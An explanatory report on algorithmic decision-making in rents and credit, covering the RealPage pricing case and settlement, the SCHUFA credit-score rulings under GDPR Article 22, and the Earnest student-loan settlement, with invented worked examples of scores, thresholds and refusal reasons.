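Every morning, a property manager could accept the recommended rent, keep the previous day's or enter another. The decision was hers, but accepting took less effort than the alternatives. She could accept the recommendations for all floor plans at once, but she had to handle each departure separately and give a business reason for it, such as construction nearby, rather than just a preference for a different rent. The reasons went to a RealPage pricing adviser or to a RealPage-certified specialist who worked for the landlord. If the adviser disagreed, the dispute went to the manager's superior.

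Landlords could also skip the morning decision by turning on auto-accept, which put a recommendation into effect if it stayed within certain limits. By default, these were a 3% change in a day and 8% in a week, so a $2,000 rent could rise by $60 in a day and $160 in a week without anyone approving it. Another option reduced any recommendation above the limit to the limit and then applied it. If the landlord had set a 4% limit, a recommended 5% rise became a 4% rise.

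These limits would have blocked bordeebook's daily jumps, but they restrict only how fast a price changes. A $100 price rising 8% a week would still reach $1 million in about 120 weeks. Vacancies keep rents from rising like that, because the software responds when leasing falls behind.

In internal guidance, RealPage told staff to confirm that auto-accept was on when a new client started. It also taught advisers to suggest that landlords who refused turn it on with limits of 0%, so that it accepted nothing. The Justice Department infers that RealPage wanted to shift the discussion from whether to use auto-accept to how wide its limits should be.

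Competitors' data could affect rents even when a manager rejected every recommendation. After the manager entered a price for a floor plan, the software adjusted it for each apartment, move-in date and lease length. If many apartments were due to become vacant in 12 months, it raised the price of a 12-month lease to steer tenants towards 11 or 13 months. If a setting that RealPage strongly recommended was on, this calculation also included the dates on which competitors' leases would end. The adjustment could raise rents but not lower them.

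Tenants saw only the resulting price. Landlords who used RealPage's advisers agreed to quote only the software's prices, which left leasing agents little room to bargain.

### How often landlords accepted

RealPage counts a recommendation as accepted if the final price for the floor plan is within 1% of it. According to the complaint, the average acceptance rate for new leases by that measure was between 40% and 50% from January 2017 to June 2023. Nearly 60% of final prices were within 2.5% of the recommendation, and more than 85% were within 5%.

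RealPage maintains that landlords are free to refuse its recommended prices. By the narrow measure, managers departed from the recommendation at least half the time, which gives this claim some support. They followed the software less closely than volunteers followed recommendations in Wilson and colleagues' hiring experiment, where the volunteers reproduced moderately biased recommendations almost exactly.

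The 85% figure is weaker evidence of influence than it looks. Five per cent of a $2,000 rent is $100 in either direction, and recommendations within the default limits usually can't have moved that far overnight. A manager who ignored the software and kept yesterday's rent could easily land within 5% of today's recommendation. On the other hand, a manager who accepts only half of every recommended increase still ends up with a much higher rent over time. The rates also don't separate recommendations approved by a manager from those accepted automatically, so they don't show how many rents took effect without human review.

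RealPage called the allegations "baseless", according to Multifamily Executive's *Justice Department Sues RealPage for Alleged Algorithmic Pricing Scheme*. Bloomberg Government's *Thoma Bravo’s RealPage Sued by US in Rental Collusion Case* reported that the company also said its products work much as they did when the Justice Department reviewed them some years earlier. RealPage's lawyer Stephen Weissman pointed out that the original lawsuit did not accuse landlords of colluding with one another. In the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *RealPage faces new antitrust claims from DOJ*, he blamed high rents on the supply of housing.

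### Matching prices without an agreement

Weissman's point about collusion matters because US antitrust law bans agreements that restrain competition, and landlords can charge similar rents without having agreed to. But if enough landlords accept the rents that software recommends, the result can be much the same as an agreement. In an invented example, two landlords each own a building with 100 similar apartments.

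| Rent in building A | Rent in building B | A lets | B lets | A's monthly income | B's monthly income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $2,000 | 95 | 95 | $190,000 | $190,000 |
| $2,000 | $2,100 | 99 | 89 | $198,000 | $186,900 |
| $2,100 | $2,100 | 93 | 93 | $195,300 | $195,300 |

Both landlords earn more if they both charge $2,100 than if they both charge $2,000. But if B charges $2,100, A earns more by staying at $2,000 and taking some of B's tenants. The same is true for B, so if each landlord pursues its own interest, both end up at $2,000. Competition protects tenants here only because someone at each building is willing to undercut the other.

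Suppose both landlords use the same software, it recommends $2,100 to each, and both accept by default. They earn what they would have earned from a secret deal, without speaking to each other or looking at each other's rent. Meanwhile, 186 tenants each pay $100 more a month, and four fewer apartments are occupied. For the rent to fall, a manager has to notice the empty apartments, choose a lower rent and defend it to an adviser and perhaps to her boss.

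The example assumes that the software recommends the higher rent to both, and the complaint gives several reasons why it might. AIRM learned a single set of weights from millions of leases and applied it to its clients across the country, so competitors who once reacted to a slow month in their own ways now tended to react alike. When neighbours' rents rose, the software recommended following them. And if every building in an area accepted the recommendations by default, the market minimum could not fall until someone overrode the software.

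Two landlords' rents can also match for innocent reasons. If a large employer moves into a city, well-informed landlords will all raise rents, with or without shared software. Falling markets are a better test, because competing landlords with empty apartments should cut their rents. RealPage promised in its marketing to help clients "avoid the race to the bottom in down markets". In 2023, one landlord complained that AIRM was recommending increases for a building with too many vacancies while nearby rents fell. An executive replied that a lower rent would not attract many more tenants. That could be true for one building, but it is less likely for a whole neighbourhood where every landlord receives similar advice.

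The complaint also describes landlords coordinating directly. Staff at competing landlords emailed each other about planned increases, and at an online meeting of YieldStar users in May 2021, representatives of 15 landlords typed their plans into the chat. One from Willow Bridge, a large apartment manager, asked, "Are we deciding as a group to remove hesitation? :)". If the allegations are true, some of the alignment in pricing came from conversations, which makes the effect of the software alone hard to isolate.

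### What it may have cost tenants

RealPage told prospective clients that access to competitors' data could help them outperform nearby properties by 2% to 7%. This sales claim does not measure the effect on overall rents, because if every landlord raises rents together, none of them outperforms the others.

In an independent study, *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, the economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim combined records of when management companies adopted pricing software with data on apartment buildings from 2005 to 2019. They compared buildings that used the software with others in the same markets. Managers using the software raised rents more in booms but also cut them more in downturns. That pattern fits a tool that tracks demand well, and is hard to reconcile with the claim that the software resists every decrease.

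Calder-Wang and Kim then modelled how tenants choose between buildings and tested whether rents were better explained by each landlord maximising its own profit or by landlords using the software maximising their joint profit. Joint profit maximisation explained the rents better. Under that assumption, they estimated that coordination added about $25 a month to the average rent in the affected buildings.

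The $25 is a model estimate rather than a direct observation. If the model's assumptions about landlords' costs or how readily tenants move are wrong, the $25 could reflect ordinary profit margins instead of coordination. Companies also chose when to adopt the software, and early adopters may have run better buildings or operated in faster-growing areas. The data end in 2019, so the estimate may not hold for AIRM or for the steep rent increases after the pandemic. Still, the size is plausible. On a $2,000 rent, $25 is just over 1%, which would be consistent with Weissman's view that a lack of housing explains most of the problem, though it would still cost each tenant $300 a year.

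### The settlement

The Justice Department and RealPage proposed a settlement on 24 November 2025. RealPage pays no damages and admits no wrongdoing, according to the Associated Press's *New limits for a rent algorithm* (2025). The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) describes the changes the settlement requires.

| Feature | As the complaint describes it | Under the settlement |
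|---|---|---|
| Competitors' confidential data in daily pricing | Used at almost every step | Banned, with narrow exceptions |
| Confidential data for training the models | Updated three or four times a year | At least 12 months old and not from current leases |
| Market minimum and maximum | Firm minimum, flexible maximum | Equal room in both directions, with the percentage set by the landlord |
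| Auto-accept | Default limits of 3% a day and 8% a week | Each landlord sets its own limits |
| Refusing a recommendation | Separate reasons, with disputes going to a superior | RealPage may not obstruct refusals or reward acceptance |

RealPage must also stop surveying landlords for its pricing software, and a monitor will check its compliance for at least three years. The judgment lasts seven years, though the government can end it after four.

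The ban on current data removes the part of the system that most resembled competitors sharing their private records. But the deal does little about the effect of accepting prices by default, which remains legal. A landlord that chooses its own limits for automatic acceptance can set them as wide as it likes and let rents change without human review. Clients can also keep sharing models trained on older data, so their reactions to a change in demand may still be more alike than those of managers working independently. The terms apply to one company and forbid much of what the complaint objected to, so a critic quoted in Common Dreams' *'Terrible for Renters'* overstates the deal's effect in saying that it "gives a green light to algorithmic price-fixing across the economy".

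The government still supported its deal with RealPage after receiving eight public comments, according to the Justice Department's *Response to Public Comments* (2026). A filing of 6 July by the Justice Department (2026) refers to the judgment as "entered", which suggests that the court has approved it. RealPage had to follow the terms in the meantime. Also on 6 July, the government proposed a settlement with Willow Bridge, which manages more than 240,000 apartments. The settlement would bar Willow Bridge from using pricing software that draws on other landlords' confidential data, according to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026).

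The states that sued RealPage alongside the federal government are still pursuing their claims. They have asked the court to reject RealPage's argument that the federal settlement leaves them nothing to sue over, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. Tenants brought separate class actions against RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators, and a federal court in Tennessee has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million, as Strupp reported in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (2026).

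## SCHUFA: when a credit score counts as the decision

The EU's highest court has held that when a bank relies heavily on a credit bureau's score, the bureau makes a decision just by calculating the score. By contrast, a landlord who accepts every rent that RealPage's software recommends is still legally the one who sets the rent.

The bureau in that case was SCHUFA, which collects records of debts and payments in Germany and sells assessments of people to banks, phone companies, landlords and other businesses. It holds data on 67.9 million people and handles about 320,000 enquiries a day, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*. Bank employees used to judge from payslips and a conversation whether someone would repay. Now the bank can receive a percentage score from SCHUFA before any employee has looked at the application, and it may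 be that none ever does.

### From a payment record to a percentage

SCHUFA assumes that a person will behave as others with similar characteristics did, as the Court of Justice of the European Union explained in its judgment on the company (CJEU, 2023). A score of 95% means that about 95 out of 100 people in such a group met their obligations. SCHUFA's old scoring system used more than 250 criteria and produced separate scores for six industries, according to a presentation by Blasek (2025).

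This invented scorecard is far simpler:

| Item on file | Possible points | This applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Missed payments | None: 1.5; one or more: −1.5 | 1.5 |
| Oldest account | Over ten years: 0.8; newer: 0 | 0 |
| Credit requests in the past year | None: 0.5; one or two: 0; three or more: −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Total (z) | | 1.8 |

The formula that the spam filter used turns the total into a probability:

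p = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.8)) ≈ 0.858

The applicant has never missed a payment, but her score is only about 86%. She loses points because people with new accounts and many credit requests have defaulted more often than others.

The bank then applies its threshold. Suppose it earns €400 on a loan that the customer repays and loses €3,600 on one that she doesn't. It breaks even when:

400 × p = 3,600 × (1 − p), so p = 0.90

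The bank therefore refuses everyone below 90%. If it lent to 100 people with this applicant's score, it would earn €34,400 from the 86 who repaid and lose €50,400 on the other 14. Refusing all 100 saves the bank €16,000 but denies loans to 86 people who would have repaid. If the applicant had made no credit requests in the past year, her total would be 3.0 and her score 95%, and she would get the loan.

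Besides giving borrowers a quick answer, scoring can keep an employee's opinion of their accent or clothes out of the decision.

### A refused loan of €5,000

In July 2018 a woman identified in court papers as OQ applied for €5,000 from EasyCredit, a loan service run by TeamBank. The bank used a special SCHUFA scorecard for EasyCredit because the service attracts riskier borrowers than ordinary banking. The scorecard took into account past defaults by TeamBank's borrowers and gave harsher results than SCHUFA's standard score for banks. OQ scored 85.96%, which was labelled "significantly increased to high risk". TeamBank refused the loan, although SCHUFA had no record of missed payments and she had met her mortgage commitments, according to PPC Land.

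OQ asked SCHUFA to explain. It told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but would not list the factors or their weights, which it called trade secrets. It also said that its clients made the actual decisions, much as Workday says employers do.

The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who supervises SCHUFA, found this answer sufficient in June 2020. OQ challenged the commissioner's finding in the Administrative Court of Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU in October 2021 whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision.

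### What Article 22 prohibits

The answer depended on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. The article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without any human intervention.

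The CJEU reads this right as a prohibition, so companies must comply even if nobody complains. There are three exceptions:

1. The decision is necessary for entering into or carrying out a contract with the person.
2. EU or national law authorises it and includes suitable safeguards.
3. The person has explicitly consented.

A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. According to the CJEU, a national law that authorises automated decisions has to guarantee the same rights.

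Article 22 therefore allows much automation. A lender that qualifies for an exception can let software refuse applications, as long as an employee reviews the refusal if the applicant objects. Only people who know they can ask for a review will get one. Lenders and regulators can also disagree about what "necessary" means. A bank could always pay someone to read each application, but it might argue that this would make a €500 loan too expensive to offer.

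### Why the score itself can be the decision

Article 22 applies only to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. SCHUFA's scoring was clearly automated. The CJEU interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation, such as a credit score. Whether the score had a significant effect depended on how banks used it, and the Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

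The CJEU concluded that a bureau makes an automated decision when it calculates a score that a company "draws strongly" on to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The court also describes such a score as playing "a determining role".

The main reason was a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score. The bank might owe the applicant an explanation but generally couldn't give one, because it doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score. The lawyers Boardman and Lölfing point out in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings* that the judgment closes this gap by placing the duties under Article 22 on the credit bureau. The judgment was also the court's first interpretation of Article 22, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023).

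Under this reasoning, whether a score is a decision depends on what someone else later does with it. An 86% score is a decision if a bank refuses everyone below 90%, but only information if a landlord sees it and ignores it. When SCHUFA sends the score, it may not know which will happen. The CJEU did not examine how TeamBank used the scores, because it relied on the Wiesbaden court's findings. Later disputes have therefore been mostly about evidence of how much a particular company relied on a particular score.

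A score that counts as a decision is unlawful unless an exception applies. The contract exception fits SCHUFA poorly, because the applicant wants a contract with the bank, not SCHUFA. SCHUFA could instead rely on a national law, but the Wiesbaden court had serious doubts about the German law, which regulated how companies used scores, not how bureaus created them.

### What an explanation must contain

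The 2023 judgment did not settle how much a bureau must explain. That question arose in an Austrian case, in which a mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy enough. When she asked why, the information she received suggested that her credit standing was very good. The bureau said it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting".

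An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough, but the authorities in Vienna declined to enforce the ruling. An expert advising another court thought the woman should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges within which a value stayed the same. The expert also thought she should get a list of scores calculated by the same rule over a year, so that she could check the answer.

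The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) gives people a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Even if the system is complex, the bureau must make clear which of the person's data it used and how. A formula alone is not enough, nor is a description of every step, because most people could not understand either. The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

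With the invented scorecard, the bureau could write: "You made at least three credit requests in the past year. If you had made none, your score would have been 95% instead of 86%." This is more useful to the applicant than the formula. If she made only two requests and a bank reported one of them twice, she now knows to dispute the number of requests.

An explanation of this kind reveals part of the scorecard. Anyone who knows the formula can use the rise from 85.8% to 95.3% to calculate that the difference is worth 1.2 points. With enough such explanations, a competitor could reconstruct the scorecard, though this would be much harder with 250 criteria than with three.

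The CJEU accepted that trade secrets deserve protection, but the bureau cannot refuse to answer just by invoking them. It has to give the information it wants to protect to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The court also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. Weighing each case separately is fair to both sides but slow. This dispute was over a contract worth €120 a year, and more than five years passed between the Austrian court's ruling and the CJEU's.

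### The 85.96% score back in Wiesbaden

In late 2025 the Wiesbaden court applied both judgments to OQ's score and ruled that SCHUFA had not explained it adequately. According to the court's press release, as summarised in IHK Saarland's *Newsletter Datenschutz* (2026), a chamber of commerce bulletin, SCHUFA may keep its algorithm secret, but its explanation must address OQ's own case and not just give general information about scoring.

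According to PPC Land, SCHUFA has to identify the types of data it used, explain why they help predict repayment, and disclose whether it used data about her neighbourhood. It must also rank the factors by their influence on her score and describe how changes in them would have altered it.

SCHUFA must also explain why 85.96% counted as a high risk. The score implies that about one in seven comparable borrowers will not repay, though many people would take 86% for a good result. SCHUFA had replied that EasyCredit's customers default more often. That may be why the bank wanted a stricter scorecard, but it doesn't explain why this applicant, with a clean record, did badly on it.

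The court saw no good reason for secrecy, partly because SCHUFA had announced in April 2025 that it would introduce a score people could calculate themselves. A company that plans to publish its new point values will find it harder to argue that explaining one old score would do serious damage. The old weights may still be useful to competitors, though, and the court did not order SCHUFA to publish them.

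Even this ruling did not give OQ her explanation directly. It required the Hessian commissioner to act against SCHUFA but let him choose the measure, and the court allowed an appeal. The ruling came more than seven years after TeamBank refused the loan.

### The lender's reply

TeamBank told the data protection authority that it requested the special score for every application, but that the score was only one of many factors, including income and existing debts. If so, SCHUFA can reasonably say that it did not decide anything. The Wiesbaden court still found that the bank relied on the score enough for it to count as the decision. It reasoned that a lender that needs a special scorecard because the standard one does not predict defaults well enough must be giving the result considerable weight.

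This is suggestive but not conclusive, since a bank could pay for a better score and still let its staff overrule it. The bank's own records would be better evidence. Suppose 1,000 applicants scored below its usual threshold. If it lent to only 20 of them, the score determined the outcome in nearly every case. If it lent to 400 after looking at their incomes, other facts clearly mattered. A rejected applicant can't count these cases, because the bank holds the records.

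The order of the checks matters too. If a bank considers income only for people who pass the score threshold, the score alone decides the outcome for everyone below it. The same happens to job applicants when an employer's staff read only the applications its software recommends.

A bank can also weigh other facts without involving a person, because software can combine a SCHUFA score with income and debts and refuse the application by itself. The score might then be too small a part of the result to count as SCHUFA's decision, but the refusal would be the bank's own automated decision, which the bank would have to explain. The lender's reply takes a case outside Article 22 only if an employee really examines the application and can change the result. Quickly confirming a red label, as the manager does in the ICO's case study, would be a weak basis for this defence.

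### Must a refusal come first?

OQ could identify a specific loan and the bank that had refused it. Many others sued SCHUFA without such clear evidence, and German courts treated them very differently.

The Bremen Regional Court awarded €1,000 in damages to a man whose score had prevented him from renting a home or getting insurance, according to IamExpat's *Consumers can’t be denied contracts based on auto SCHUFA score, court rules*. The headline overstates the rule, because Article 22 has exceptions. Other courts dismissed similar claims because the plaintiffs only suspected that a score had harmed them, and some of these courts accepted that the weights were trade secrets. By contrast, the Higher Regional Court in Dresden required SCHUFA to disclose its weighting to people almost regardless of whether anyone had refused them a contract.

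Germany's Federal Court of Justice overturned the Dresden judgments on 21 October 2026 and sent the four cases back for a new hearing, according to n-tv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026). SCHUFA owes a detailed explanation only if a company's decision about a contract depended decisively on the score, Nicolas (2026) reports in *SCHUFA-Urteil*.

The court also made this easier to prove. If SCHUFA sends a score and a refusal follows closely, courts will presume that the score was the reason. The lawyer Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, calls this the "lightning and thunder rule". Applicants no longer need internal documents from the bank, which they had little chance of getting. In some invented cases, the rule would probably work like this:

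| What happened | Does SCHUFA owe a detailed explanation? |
|---|---|
| Someone wants to know how her score came about | No |
| A bank receives her score and refuses a loan the same day | Yes, unless there is evidence that the score was not decisive |
| A bank receives her score, asks for payslips and refuses six weeks later | Only if she can show that the score was decisive |
| A bank receives her score and offers a loan at a higher interest rate | Unclear |

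Hesse (2026), in *SCHUFA vor Gericht*, notes that SCHUFA does not have to provide more information for now, but that consumers are better placed to prove their case. Hubrig welcomes the presumption but objects that people can find out how the scoring works only after they have lost a loan or a flat. In her view, this turns a right to control one's data into a way of limiting damage.

Her objection is strongest for unreasonable weights, which nobody can challenge in advance under this rule. It is weaker for factual mistakes because, as the CJEU pointed out, a separate part of the GDPR lets people see their data and check that it is correct, even if they haven't been refused anything. Someone whose file wrongly lists an unpaid bill can have it corrected before applying for anything.

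Austria's courts have moved in the same direction. In August 2025 the Federal Administrative Court ruled that KSV1870, an Austrian credit bureau, had to explain the scoring procedures it had actually applied, according to PPC Land. In June 2026 Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), set a limit in a case against a bureau its judgment does not name. A mail-order company had looked up a man's score in 2019. The company could automatically bar customers with poor credit information from paying by invoice or in instalments, but the lower court had not established whether it refused him anything.

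The bureau complained that it was being held responsible because it might "somehow, somewhere, at some time" have contributed to an automated decision. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof agreed that a possible contribution was not enough and overturned the ruling. The man had asked for his data two years after the company looked up his score, and by then he may have found it hard to reconstruct what had happened. The same objection applies to the KSV1870 ruling unless the score in that case led to an actual refusal.

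### Fines for refusals without reasons

Data protection authorities can also act against lenders directly, without having to ask whether a bureau's score was decisive. In September 2025 Hamburg's authority announced a fine of €492,000 against a financial company whose software had rejected several customers' credit card applications despite their good credit. When the customers asked for reasons, the company did not explain the decisions sufficiently, according to the HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025). datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* describes the replies as boilerplate. The company accepted the fine, which the authority reduced considerably because the company had cooperated and improved its procedures.

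Berlin's authority had fined a bank €300,000 in a similar case in May 2023. Enforcement Tracker, a database of data protection fines, identifies the bank as Deutsche Kreditbank and reports that the rejected customer had a good credit history and a high income. The bank refused to give the customer understandable reasons for the rejection, according to *Data protection supervisor imposes 550,000 euros in fines*, published on the city's website.

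In both cases, the authority fined the lender for failing to give explanations, not merely for letting software reject applications. A fine does not get the customer a card, but it gives lenders a reason to record why their software refuses people, which also makes it easier for an employee to reconsider a refusal. The customers in both cases had to ask for reasons, whereas US lenders must give reasons when they refuse credit.

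### A score people can calculate

SCHUFA began moving its clients to the new score in spring 2026. The score uses twelve criteria instead of more than 250, and SCHUFA publishes how many points each answer is worth. People can add up their own points and see how a change, such as another credit card, would affect the total. PwC Legal reports that they can also view their data and score at any time through a free online account, and that SCHUFA now deletes negative entries sooner.

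The published points give people more than the Federal Court of Justice requires, because they can see how the points work without first being refused. An applicant can also find a mistake if her own total differs from SCHUFA's. Hubrig calls the criteria only "supposedly" transparent. The points show how much a new account lowers an applicant's score, but not whether that penalty is justified.

They don't reveal the lender's threshold either. Two banks can receive the same score and reach opposite decisions, and a bank can also use information of its own. A customer who knows her score may not know how many points she was short, or whether the score was the reason for the decision.

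According to Hubrig, a new German provision on scoring, section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, was due to take effect on 20 November 2026. It could give credit bureaus the legal basis that the Wiesbaden court thought was missing, but only if it includes the safeguards that Article 22 requires.

The European Commission proposed amending the GDPR in November 2025. PPC Land reported at the time that the proposal would fundamentally change the rules on automated decisions, but still needed legislative approval and could take years to apply. The right to an explanation that the CJEU recognised covers only decisions under Article 22, so if the changes mean that fewer decisions count as automated, fewer people will be entitled to learn how a score affected them.

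## Earnest: student loan applications refused by rule and by model

US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, but those reasons help applicants only if they are accurate. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general, Andrea Joy Campbell, announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student loan company. Her office alleged in the settlement document, *Assurance of Discontinuance*, that Earnest's software had unlawfully refused some applicants and that the company had given some of them the wrong reason. Earnest denies the allegations, and no court has ruled on them.

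Earnest makes private student loans and refinances existing ones by replacing them with a new loan. At a traditional lender, an employee called an underwriter decides whether to lend and at what interest rate. At Earnest, applications generally went through up to three stages, which it called "prescreen decline", "quick decline" and "risk score". The first two included knockout rules. Earnest's models also gave applicants a score, which was the basis for recommending approval or refusal and, for approved applicants, a rate.

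### Refused without a green card

Until 30 June 2023, Earnest's knockout rule refused every applicant without US citizenship or a green card (permanent residence permit), regardless of income or payment record. The software applied the rule at the prescreen stage, before the applicant had submitted a full application.

Campbell alleged that the rule risked putting people at a disadvantage because of their national origin. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), the main federal law against discrimination in lending, prohibits this. Federal rules do allow lenders to consider immigration status when judging whether they could collect a debt, since they may struggle to collect from someone who leaves the country. But a lender with this concern could look at how long the visa lasts or offer a shorter loan, while Earnest's rule ended the application at once.

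The settlement document says that the rule led to refusals in Massachusetts for all three of Earnest's loan types, but not how many.

### The default rate of the applicant's college

Earnest's refinancing model included the cohort default rate of the applicant's college, a government figure for how often the college's former students default on their loans. A high rate lowered the applicant's score, even if she had never missed a payment.

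An invented example shows how this can disadvantage a racial group even if the model has no data on race. A lender receives applications from 1,000 white and 1,000 Black graduates of two colleges, A and B. In each group and at each college, 60% of applicants score 70 points for their own finances and 40% score 50. The pass mark is 65. The model deducts 10 points from graduates of College B because the college has a high default rate.

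| | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Attended College A | 800 | 400 |
| Attended College B | 200 | 600 |
| Approved on their own finances alone | 600 (60%) | 600 (60%) |
| Approved after the deduction for College B | 480 (48%) | 240 (24%) |

The deduction makes every graduate of College B fail, which lowers the impact ratio from 1 to 0.5 (24 / 48). The two groups have identical finances, so the whole gap comes from where they studied.

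Campbell alleged that Earnest's model was more likely to penalise Black and Hispanic applicants than white ones. The settlement document does not give the size of the gap.

A lender could reply that the rate improves its predictions, if graduates of College B do default more often than graduates of College A with similar finances. The Department of Education has called the rate a poor proxy for a college's quality, citing research that it largely reflects borrowers' demographics and socioeconomic status. The rate could still help a lender predict repayment, but because it reflects demographics, it is likely to act as a stand-in for race. People who refinance usually already have a job and a payment history, which are better evidence about them than their former classmates' defaults.

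Earnest removed the input in September 2017, almost eight years before the settlement. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office attributed unlawful practices to "AI use" in the full title of *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), but this model was a scorecard whose inputs and weights people had chosen because they expected them to predict default.

Campbell also alleged that Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact. A lender can run such a test by scoring past applications with and without an input and comparing approval rates between groups. Outside mortgages, federal rules generally bar lenders from asking applicants their race, so lenders must estimate it, typically from surnames and addresses. These estimates are unreliable for individuals but can reveal a large gap between groups.

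### Finding the reason for a refusal

Under ECOA, a lender that refuses credit must send an adverse action notice, normally within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The notice must state the specific main reasons for the refusal or explain how the applicant can get them. "You did not reach our minimum score" is not enough. If a knockout rule caused the refusal, the lender must name the fact that triggered it.

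Several factors usually contribute to a score, so the lender needs a way to rank them. The official commentary on the federal rules suggests comparing the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just passed. In this invented case, the pass mark is 115.

| Factor | This applicant | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income after bills | 30 | 32 | 2 |
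| Savings | 12 | 25 | 13 |
| Payment history | 40 | 41 | 1 |
| College default rate | 5 | 20 | 15 |
| Total | 87 | 118 | 31 |

The notice should name the college's default rate and the applicant's savings.

At Earnest, employees who refused an application by hand chose up to three reasons from a drop-down menu. Campbell alleged that some versions of the menu left out educational factors that the models used. When the real reason was missing, employees picked another. The applicant in the example might then read only that her savings were too low. If she saved until she had the average 25 points, her total would be 100 and the lender would refuse her again. With the correct notice, she would have known to try a lender that ignores colleges, and she might have questioned whether the factor was lawful.

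Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons for refusals. According to the settlement document, the model sometimes failed to produce a specific reason. The software then sent the case to an employee, who had to guess why the application had been refused without knowing how the model had reached its result.

### When two factors count only together

On a scorecard, each factor adds or subtracts points independently of the others. More complex models can give a factor a different weight depending on the rest of the application, which may make them more accurate but leaves no fixed number of points to compare. Suppose a model estimates these default risks:

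| | Small loan | Large loan |
|---|---|---|
| Long time in current job | 5% | 6% |
| Short time in current job | 6% | 15% |

The lender refuses anyone whose risk is above 10%. An applicant who is new in her job and wants a large loan has a risk of 15%, but either fact alone would have raised it by only one percentage point.

Lenders often divide the difference using Shapley values, a method from game theory. It adds the factors one at a time in every possible order and averages the effect of each. If the short time in the job comes first, it adds 1 point and the large loan adds 9. In the reverse order, the loan adds 1 and the job 9. Each factor therefore gets:

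(1 + 9) ÷ 2 = 5 percentage points

The two add up to the full difference between 5% and 15%, and the notice would list both.

However, the result depends on the starting point. If the lender compares her with approved applicants who also wanted large loans, the calculation starts at 6%, and her short time in the job accounts for all 9 points. The notice would then give only that reason, although a smaller loan would have got her approved. Both calculations are correct, so a lender has to decide which comparison is most useful to applicants and use it consistently. With hundreds of factors, there are too many orders to calculate, so software estimates the values, which adds another source of error.

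A lender can check a reason given in a denial notice by changing that factor in the application and running the model again. If the score hardly changes, the reason is probably wrong.

### What Earnest agreed to

Earnest paid the $2.5 million to the state without admitting any of the allegations. The attorney general may pass the money on to consumers but doesn't have to, so the people Earnest refused may get none of it.

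The company can no longer use a college's default rate or rank in its models, or refuse non-citizens automatically for lacking a green card, though it can still refuse them after a full assessment. It also cannot require applicants to give it access to their social media accounts.

Other terms concern how Earnest checks its software:

- It must test its models and knockout rules for discrimination every year, and again after events such as a model update or a credible complaint from an employee.
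- It must keep an inventory of every model and rule, with the dates of use and the test results.
- It must keep records of each automated lending decision for four years.
- It must have methods for ensuring that its models are interpretable, meaning that people can follow how the inputs affect the score, and for checking the accuracy of every reason on every notice.

Earnest must send the attorney general a compliance report, followed by annual reports for three years. These duties address most of the alleged failures, and the records would let an investigator measure a disparity that the settlement describes but does not quantify. The terms do not require an employee to examine an application before the software refuses it.

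### Federal law after July 2026

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes Regulation B, the federal rules that put ECOA into practice. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB told lenders that use complex algorithms that they still had to give specific reasons, and that being unable to explain their own model was no excuse. In a 2023 circular, it warned them against picking the closest item from its sample list when the real reason wasn't on it, much as Earnest's employees allegedly did with their menu.

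The agency withdrew the 2022 circular on 12 May 2025, according to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists the 2023 circular among the 67 documents withdrawn that month. Lenders must still give reasons, because ECOA and a section of Regulation B that the agency has left in place require it, but they now have less official guidance on how to explain a complex model's decisions.

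The CFPB made a larger change in 2026, when it removed the "effects test" from Regulation B. Under that test, which the regulation had recognised since 1977, a lending practice could be illegal because of its disparate impact. The new rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), took effect on 21 July. Most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the change.

The dispute is mainly about the wording of ECOA, which bans discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics. The CFPB argues that this phrase covers only intentional discrimination. By contrast, the Fair Housing Act also forbids lenders and landlords to "otherwise make unavailable" a home, a phrase that refers to the effect of an action. The agency adds that the effects test could push lenders to consider race in designing their policies and deter them from trying cheaper or better methods.

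Opponents cite a 1976 Senate report which said that courts and agencies could look at the effects of a lender's practices. A 2015 Supreme Court decision also gives them a good argument, because it allowed disparate impact claims under a second section of the Fair Housing Act that has no wording about effects. The CFPB replies that the court barely explained this part of its decision. The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA allows disparate impact claims.

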